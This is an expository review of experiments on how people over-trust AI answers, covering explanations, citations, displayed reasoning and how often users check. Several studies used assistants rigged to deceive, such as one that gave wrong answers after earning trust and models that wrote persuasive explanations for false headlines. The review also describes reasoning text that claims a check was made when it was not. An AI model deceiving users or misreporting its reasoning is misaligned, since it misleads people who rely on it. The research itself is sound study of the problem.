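People may skip the evidence for an answer when it is a video, because watching takes time. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer nine questions each about the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Three videos accompanied each set of three questions. The researchers randomly gave people videos of either under a minute or one to five minutes.

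One group had only the videos. A second could also question an assistant built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the videos and gave honest answers. A third had the same assistant, but it gave plausible wrong answers to the last three questions. The assistant replied in typed chat, so the experiment is about the effort of checking an answer against a video, not how persuasive a rich answer is.

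The table shows approximate accuracy for the longer videos, depending on whether people had watched the part that contained the answer.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Honest assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving assistant | 81% | 20% |

The honest assistant greatly helped people who didn't watch, and it saved time. The deceiving one left them much worse off than people with no assistant. People who watched the relevant part were mostly protected, but they had chosen to watch and may have been more careful to begin with.

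Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. It was only slightly lower when people had not watched the relevant part, even if the assistant had deceived them. The assistant did not cause all of this poor calibration. People with no assistant who skipped the relevant part of a long video were right only half the time but nearly as confident as those who had seen it.

People using the deceiving assistant answered 45% of questions without watching the relevant part of the video when the videos were short, and 60% when they were long. Møller and colleagues assigned the length at random, so this is good evidence that people check the source less when checking takes longer. They did not present the same information as written articles, so we can't tell from their experiment whether people would have checked text more often.

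Some people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of answers when the assistant was honest and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. Most people who accepted a wrong answer had little reason to expect one, because the assistant had behaved honestly for the first six questions. Møller and colleagues therefore attribute their result to trust the assistant had earned earlier, and do not claim that people would follow an assistant that deceived them from the start.

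## Explanations, displayed reasoning and citations

An assistant that tells the tenant "30 days" can add an explanation. "Clause 14.2 gives the notice period" tells the tenant where to check. "That is the notice your agreement requires" only restates the answer, but it sounds like a reason and suggests that the assistant has grounds for the figure.

Most explanations help readers check an answer but also make it seem well founded. Their effect on overreliance therefore depends on whether readers check the reasons or only notice that reasons were given.

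### Empty reasons

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the best-known evidence that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

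| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people habitually grant favours that come with a reason, without considering what the reason is. When the favour is larger, they do consider the reason, and an empty one doesn't make them more likely to agree.

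Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours. The result for small favours is also uncertain, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. With 15 people per group, the 33-point effect of the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The difference between small and large favours is even less certain. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment, with some new reasons, and did not get the same result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

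People can also let a stranger use a copier without believing anything. They may step aside to return the courtesy of being given a reason, even a weak one. But a tenant who accepts "30 days" has to believe it, or at least act as if it were true.

Researchers have since tested empty explanations, which they call placebic, on users of AI systems. The results are mixed, according to the review in *Beyond Satisfaction* by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025). In a study by Eiband and colleagues, a system that recommended healthy choices seemed as trustworthy when it gave empty explanations as when it gave real ones. Bingjie Liu found that empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had.

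Shymanski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 189 people chose the age at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pension to get the most money. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the best age after choosing. One third of the participants also got a useful explanation, one third got an empty one, and the rest got none. In a test without help, people who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones. People who had received empty explanations did no better than those who had received none. Yet the two groups that received explanations rated them as equally satisfying.

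People therefore learned from the content of good explanations even though their ratings did not show it. A company that judges explanations by user satisfaction could easily choose the empty ones. But the experiment can't show whether empty explanations cause overreliance, because the ages people saw after each practice round were always correct.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

The probability a language model assigns to an answer carries some information about how reliable that answer is, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

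In two main experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had 301 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

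The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. If people were 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% were right, the error for that group would be 30 percentage points. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident.

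Part of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions spread about evenly across the range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o 63%. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on easier, everyday questions would have overestimated it here without being gullible.

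People's poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because there were plenty of both. Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and always giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones scores 1. If ties count as half, Ruth, who was 80% sure of everything, scores 0.5, and Omar, who sorted his answers into two piles, scores about 0.88. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored about 0.6 for all three models, slightly better than guessing.

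In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated certainty and length of the explanations. Each answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

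The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase about certainty, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one. The added detail therefore seems to have raised trust without improving judgement. However, most participants knew little about the subjects and could hardly have used the extra details to check an answer. A physicist might have gained more from the long explanation of colliding carts.

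The wording about certainty strongly affected participants' confidence, even though it was unrelated to the model's confidence in the experiment. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, Steyvers and colleagues selected only the existing ratings where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. Among these ratings, both calibration and discrimination were better than with the models' ordinary explanations. This analysis simulates matched wording, and people who regularly used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence might respond differently.

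In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. A doubtful answer can still be the most likely one. If it has a 40% chance of being right and the other three options share the remaining 60% equally, each of those has only a 20% chance, so someone with no other information should keep the doubtful answer. When participants replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers are doubtful is mainly useful to people who can look up more information.

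### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In 2021, before chatbots were common, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations from an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. The explanations made people more likely to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their joint decisions more accurate.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same with a modern chatbot's prose. They asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time, with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Participants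 were not told which answers were right.

The first two columns of figures in the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The third shows how often people were right. The last column gives an estimate of how often they would be right if Theta were correct 80% of the time and they agreed with it at the same rates.

| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy with a better Theta |
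|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. ChatGPT had written them on request for both sides of every question, and people couldn't tell the difference in quality. Without sources, they rated the justifications for wrong answers 5.51 out of 7 and those for right answers 5.52.

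The explanations still helped people accept right answers, a third of which they had rejected when given no explanation. Explanations reduced this underreliance more than they increased overreliance, though the difference was not reliable. As the last column shows, explanations help more when the assistant is usually right. The estimate is rough, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions on which intuition is misleading. That is also why, without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones.

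The evidence that explanations reduce scrutiny is clearer. After each response, people could write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied. When a wrong answer came without an explanation or sources, 65% wanted to ask something, but only 28% did when it came with an explanation. Some of the missing questions were probably just "why?", which the explanation had already answered. But asking fewer questions also gives people fewer chances to discover that an answer is wrong.

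Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that explanations can expose errors, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and the three questions with contradictions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most people still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, although the evidence against them was on the screen.

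### Reasons for false headlines

A model can also produce reasons for a false claim because someone wants it to. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

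| Effect of a wrong verdict on belief, in points on the scale | False headline | True headline |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Adding explanations made wrong verdicts considerably more persuasive, but the verdict alone had more than twice the effect of the added explanation. People deferred a good deal to a system that presented itself as a fact-checker, even when it gave no reasons.

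Danry and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. They had not planned this analysis. They suggest this is because false claims are more novel and emotional, but there may be a simpler reason. If people's first ratings already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations could not move them as far. A person who starts at 4 for a true headline can rise by only one point but fall by three.

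MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also examined whether the AI's explanations were logically valid, meaning that if an explanation were true, the verdict would have to be right. For example, the AI supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour to publicise a different campaign. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the organisation had announced the event. The paper describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline.

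Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found in the 2024 version of their research, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, that people believed false headlines about a third of a point less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. They detected no protective effect for true headlines. The result counts against the strongest reading of Langer's experiment, that any reason would do, because people at least sometimes noticed whether the reason supported the conclusion.

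This evidence is limited because it covers only 28 headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation. The valid and invalid explanations were therefore about different stories, some of which may have been more believable than others. Such material is also hard to label. Among its trivia examples, the same version labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the headline results.

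Readers who check only the logic of an explanation can catch bad inferences but not false premises. For example, an AI might tell a tenant, "The agreement runs for less than a year, and such agreements need 30 days' notice, so you need to give 30 days." The argument is valid, but if the agreement runs for three years, its first premise is false, and the tenant has to check the dates to find that out.

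People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains this. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a persuasive explanation may have made them feel well informed.

### Reasoning shown on the screen

Many models now work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and some assistants show users the text or a summary of it. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so it may seem more revealing than an explanation added afterwards.

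*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in displayed reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, Park and colleagues had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They asked people whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

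| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Showing the reasoning let most people catch the contradictions and inventions, and they trusted the system less as a result. Missing steps were much harder to find. A reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences on the screen, but has to know what the argument needs to notice that a step is missing. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six current models produced on their own.

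These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because being asked about errors prompted people to look for them. Some of the reports must also have been guesses, since 16% of people reported an error when the reasoning was sound.

In Park and colleagues' experiment, confident phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that" cut the odds that people would report an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. If half the readers would have reported an error in neutral prose, about 38% would have done so in the confident version. The confident tone had no detectable effect on agreement or reported trust, so a researcher who measured only trust would have missed the drop in scrutiny. This is good evidence for premise 2, because Park and colleagues assigned the tone at random and changed only a few words.

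People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report an error. They may have read the reasoning less critically because they liked its conclusion. But finding an error could also have led people to disagree, since everyone answered the question about errors first.

Everyone in the experiment saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust a wrong verdict more when they can see the steps. Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer to that comparison, though its explanations were single paragraphs supporting an answer, not records of a model working towards one. The moral verdicts also complicate the results, because people can reasonably disagree with them however good the reasoning.

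Kim and colleagues note that a chatbot's explanation gives evidence for its answer but doesn't necessarily reflect the process that produced it. In their materials, ChatGPT readily explained why each wrong answer was correct. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the model chose its answer before it was asked for an explanation. Steps that a model writes before answering are more likely to influence the answer, but they can still leave out something that affected it.

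How much this matters depends on what the reader does with the text. Someone who checks every line of a proof doesn't need to know how its author found it, because checking the lines is enough to show whether the proof is correct. But readers often treat the steps as a sign of care. Suppose the assistant shows the tenant the line "Checking the termination clause… 30 days", when it has never opened the agreement and has produced a figure that is common in such contracts. The tenant may reasonably believe that the clause has been checked. The displayed reasoning is then worse than none, because the tenant skips a check they would otherwise have made.

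### Citations that people trust and seldom open

A citation should be the most useful explanation for a factual answer, since it leads to evidence outside the assistant's text. Its mere presence can also make the answer look credible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects by giving some people citations unrelated to the answer.

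In one experiment, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted each answer, from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw links that a web search had found for the answer, and others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five, so five citations raised trust about as much as one did. The increase was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and trust was already high without citations.

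Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures give this only weak support. In their statistical model, a citation added 0.39 points to trust, but 0.27 of that was lost if the citation was random. So random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations, which could easily be chance. Their analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The lower ratings for random citations suggest that some people noticed the mismatch or were put off by it.

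Ding and colleagues counted participants as checking a citation when they held the mouse pointer over its number, which showed the web address. Participants did this for 10% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of the people who got citations did it at least once. These figures overstate how much people checked, because a pointer can cross a number by accident and an address reveals little about the page's content.

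Trust was lower for the answers that people checked, perhaps because they checked the answers they already doubted, as may also have happened with the optional button in Liao and Sundar's experiment. More surprisingly, people who had looked at a random citation did not trust the chatbot less on later questions, even though an irrelevant source is good evidence that an assistant's citations are unreliable.

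Ding and colleagues did not record whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so they can't say how much of the trust was misplaced. The relevant links were also not the chatbot's sources, because the search engine found them after the chatbot had written its answer, though they were still useful for checking it.

Kim and colleagues measured how sources affect reliance, with more encouraging results. When there was no explanation, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68% and increased agreement with right ones from 67% to 73%. Sources therefore helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, which explanations did not clearly do. The links in the study were real and relevant, which users can't take for granted elsewhere.

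Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click, and 20% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful in general. Yet they still answered wrongly nearly two thirds of the time, after opening a page that could have corrected them. After clicking, a person still has to find the relevant line in a long web page and work out that it contradicts the assistant, which takes effort.

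### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that whether explanations increase overreliance depends on how much work they save. They think people who ignore an explanation are often making a sensible choice, because studying it would take about as much effort as doing the task themselves.

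In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance changed with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money people could earn for a right answer. These differences are hard to account for if people automatically defer to anything that looks like an explanation. In some conditions, explanations reduced overreliance.

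A maze shows why explanations might help people check an AI's answer. Suppose the AI claims that exit C is the right one. Without an explanation, a person can only check this by solving the maze, which may take several minutes. If the AI also draws its path, the person can trace the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check requires only what is on the page, and it catches any wrong path. For a very easy maze, the drawn path saves little time because solving the maze is almost as quick as checking the path.

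Suppose the AI states that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs and adds a paragraph about the skin's role in storing moisture. The paragraph contains further claims from the same source, and each would need its own check. A reader who can't look anything up can't do those checks, so the only new information they have for deciding whether to accept the answer is how convincing the paragraph sounds.

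Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalised this point in 2023. They argued that an explanation must let people verify the AI's answer if it is to help them make better decisions than they or the AI could make alone, and that most explanations don't let them do this. They defend explanations in principle but agree with much of the criticism of them in practice. Their argument fits the results of Bansal and colleagues if reading the AI's reasons did not make its advice much easier to verify.

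A rough rule for when checking is worthwhile makes the argument more precise:

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

If the tenant thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant is wrong, and a mistake would cost $1,000 in lost deposit, a check that is sure to find any error is worth up to $100 of effort. Looking up clause 14.2 takes far less effort than that. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues received $3.75 whatever they answered, so even a click may not have been worth the trouble. Their low rate of clicking is therefore weak evidence about what people do when a mistake would hurt them.

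But an explanation can change both the effort of checking and the expected benefit. A clause number makes the answer easier to check, and it may also make the tenant think the answer is less likely to be wrong. If the perceived chance of error falls from 10% to 1%, the check is worth only $10, which still easily justifies half a minute with the contract. But if the tenant takes the clause number as proof and sees no chance of error, even the quickest check will not seem worth making. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account is thus compatible with the idea that explanations work as a signal. People may weigh effort against benefit sensibly while their estimate of the risk depends on how well founded an answer looks.

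People also sometimes skip easy checks. Readers could reject the claim about Brazil by comparing two numbers on the screen, yet most people accepted wrong answers of this kind. Low stakes may explain this too. People may also not think about checking until something makes them suspicious, as Levine's theory would predict. In that case, making checks easier does little for those who never think to check.

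Few everyday answers are as easy to check as the solution to a maze. A computer program comes fairly close if the user can run it on an example, and so does a calculation with every step written out. A tenant asking about a contract can confirm that the assistant quoted a clause correctly, but that doesn't show the answer is right. Suppose clause 14.2 did say 30 days, but clause 22 extended the period to 60 for anyone who, like this tenant, had lived there for more than a year. The citation would be accurate and take half a minute to check, but checking it would make the tenant more confident in the wrong answer. The error would be an omission, the kind that readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues were least likely to find.

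## How often people check AI answers

Ratings of trust or credibility don't show how often people accept wrong answers. To measure that, researchers have to record what people do, such as accepting an answer, asking for evidence or admitting that they don't know. Several recent studies have done this and found that people often accept wrong answers. But none of them reports comparing a polished answer with a plain one that has the same content, so they can't show whether fluency is the reason.

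### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator.

Three preregistered experiments included 1,372 people in all. Each person attempted seven trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer, like the bat-and-ball problem. Most people could consult a chatbot, built on GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

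| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | Correct AI | Faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, with money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot helped people when it was right and harmed them when it was wrong. It also made them more confident in their answers. In Experiment 1, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

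An often-quoted figure from the paper is that when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. However, people often did not consult the chatbot. In Experiment 1, they consulted it on 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, and followed it in 79.8% of those cases. They therefore followed it on about 42% of all the questions for which it had a wrong answer.

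Many of these people would have been wrong anyway. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents and then reads the same answer in the chat has surrendered little to the AI. Comparing people who had faulty AI with the group that had none gives a better estimate of the harm. In Experiment 1, faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions. If it did so only where people consulted it, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 / 0.528). That is a large effect, but much smaller than 73.2%.

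The experiments also can't show how much people thought before they agreed with the chatbot. Shaw and Nave count every accepted error as surrender, even if the person worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Experiment 2, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each question. They consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without a limit (on 49.9% of questions, against 53.9%), although Shaw and Nave had expected them to rely on it more. They followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). The time limit mostly lowered people's accuracy on the puzzles, with or without help. Part of the drop came from the scoring, since running out of time counted as a wrong answer and using the chatbot took up some of the 30 seconds.

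Money and feedback made more difference. In Experiment 3, some participants earned $0.20 and a chance at a $20 prize for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because everyone in this group got both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

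Even with financial incentives and feedback, people were about 19 points less accurate with faulty AI than without AI. The drop was about 12 points for people who had neither. This difference is uncertain because accuracy without AI was measured with only one question per person. But the incentives clearly improved people's own reasoning at least as much as their ability to resist bad advice.

Shaw and Nave suggest that people scrutinise the chatbot's answers less because they treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative. This is their interpretation. They never varied fluency, so a chatbot that replied only "ten cents" might have misled just as many people. They list fluency among the factors that probably matter and that later experiments could vary.

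### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on overreliance make people give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also admit that they don't know, which stops them from passing on an error. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

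The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of them wrong. For example, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked about her car, the model replied that she has a 2007 Fiat 500 and that it reflects her practical and resourceful nature.

The table shows the results of Experiment 3, in which some of the 843 participants could ask for the model's advice and the rest could not. Half of each group gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The column for wrong answers was calculated by subtracting the other two columns from the total.

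| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI available | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

People with access to AI gave about twice as many wrong answers as people without it. With money at stake, these rates would cost them about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. Their share of right answers fell along with their share of "I don't know", so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

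The other experiments gave similar results. Without money at stake, people who had no AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time, depending on the experiment, compared with 1% to 6% for people who had AI. The effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the model. In Experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically next to every question, and the share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 35% to 1%.

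Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in Experiment 2. When no money was at stake, it averaged 30 out of 100 among people without AI and 76 among people with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines this with a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% in a different experiment, as if both changes came from the same people. In Experiment 2, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues think that asking people how confident they were may have encouraged them to guess.

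### Lower standards or higher confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their figures also fit a simpler account, in which people keep the same threshold but wrongly believe they have passed it. When a right answer earns ten cents and a wrong one costs ten cents, it pays to answer if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Experiment 2, people with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, so it made sense for them to answer, but they were overconfident.

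The researchers also argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the model was almost always wrong. But participants couldn't have known that in advance. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but often got the others right. Someone used to those models could reasonably have expected a correct answer. Participants' trust was misplaced because it was much too high for this model on these questions, but it may have come from good experience with better models. If the advice had usually been right, fewer admissions of ignorance would have been an improvement.

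Marcoccia and colleagues leave open three possible causes. The cause may be fluency, people may trust the AI, or having an answer in front of them may make it feel less risky to commit to one. An experiment could test fluency by showing some people only the words "Fiat 500" and others the sentence about Monica's resourceful nature. The researchers didn't record whether people looked anything up elsewhere.

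### Plans with a missing step

Park and colleagues found that people often overlook a missing step in an AI's reasoning, and people may also overlook missing steps in practical advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Some participants saw a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed important steps.

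In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, and they looked at it for 81% of the events. The researchers had removed one step from each of the AI's plans. People who looked included the missing step in 15% of their own plans, compared with 30% for people who hadn't looked. The people who declined help were more confident in their planning, so they may also have been better at it.

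The second experiment removed this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to see the AI's plans or to work alone. People who saw the plans included 18% of the missing steps, and people who worked alone included 25%. The gap is smaller than in the first experiment but is better evidence that the advice itself caused people to miss steps.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the advice thoroughly, even though the most complete plan for each event won $10. That is plausible, but a person can read a plan carefully and still not think of what is missing. The advice also helped overall: in the second experiment, plans covered about 56% of the steps in a model answer when people had seen the AI's plan and 44% when they hadn't. A planner who wants to cover as many steps as possible would be right to use the AI's plan, and would do even better by writing a short list before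 looking at it.

Seeing the advice also raised people's confidence in the AI for that event, even though the advice was incomplete. Colombatto and colleagues report that it raised people's self-confidence too, but their figures provide little support for this. Average self-confidence after the task was the same in both groups, though it was less closely linked to self-confidence beforehand among people who had seen the advice. None of these changes carried over to the next event that people planned alone.

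The first experiment presented the advice as either full prose or bullet points. Comparing the two might have provided evidence about fluency, but the paper doesn't report the result.

### What users type back

Biswas and Lin studied what people do with chatbot answers they wanted for their own purposes, whereas participants in experiments usually answer questions that somebody else chose, about things that don't affect them. For the study, they collected 489,283 pairs, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that users shared publicly, and the rest from people who agreed to let researchers record their chats.

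A language model sorted the replies. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users visibly questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for a source or confirmation or by disputing the answer.

This percentage could be too high as an estimate of how often people check, because it leaves out every answer that got no reply, such as when a tenant reads "30 days" and closes the window. It could also be too low, since a user who keeps chatting may have checked the contract without mentioning it. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies the model labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

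The answers often sounded well sourced. Of those that could be checked, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, while only 1.33% contained a web address. This ratio of 24 to 1 is probably exaggerated. In a small audit, only about two thirds of the passages the software detected actually appealed to authority, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The records also omit some sources that users saw on the screen.

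Users checked and challenged answers more often when the answers appealed to authority or had any of several other features. For example, after answers that contained a web address, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.73 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.86 times as high. These comparisons adjust for the opening topic, the length of the answer, the platform and other factors. Less questioning would be expected if such language simply lulled people into acceptance.

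Biswas and Lin did not assign the features of answers at random, so their results don't show that citing an authority makes people sceptical. Chatbots may cite authorities mainly when a question is disputed or important, and users may question those answers for the same reason. The researchers also did not measure polish. Records of this kind are unlikely to settle whether polish matters, because modern chatbots write nearly everything fluently, leaving few clumsy answers for comparison. The researchers didn't test whether the answers were correct either, so they can't say whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

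Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five exchanges that could be checked, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were nearly three times as likely to fall in that tenth as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). This makes sense, because a user who tries a suggested repair soon finds out whether it works, but may not notice a wrong date in a well-written letter.

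### Asking the same assistant again

Some of the checking in these records would do little to catch an error. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but the reply comes from the same chatbot that made the mistake. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave planted errors. The tasks were to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen.

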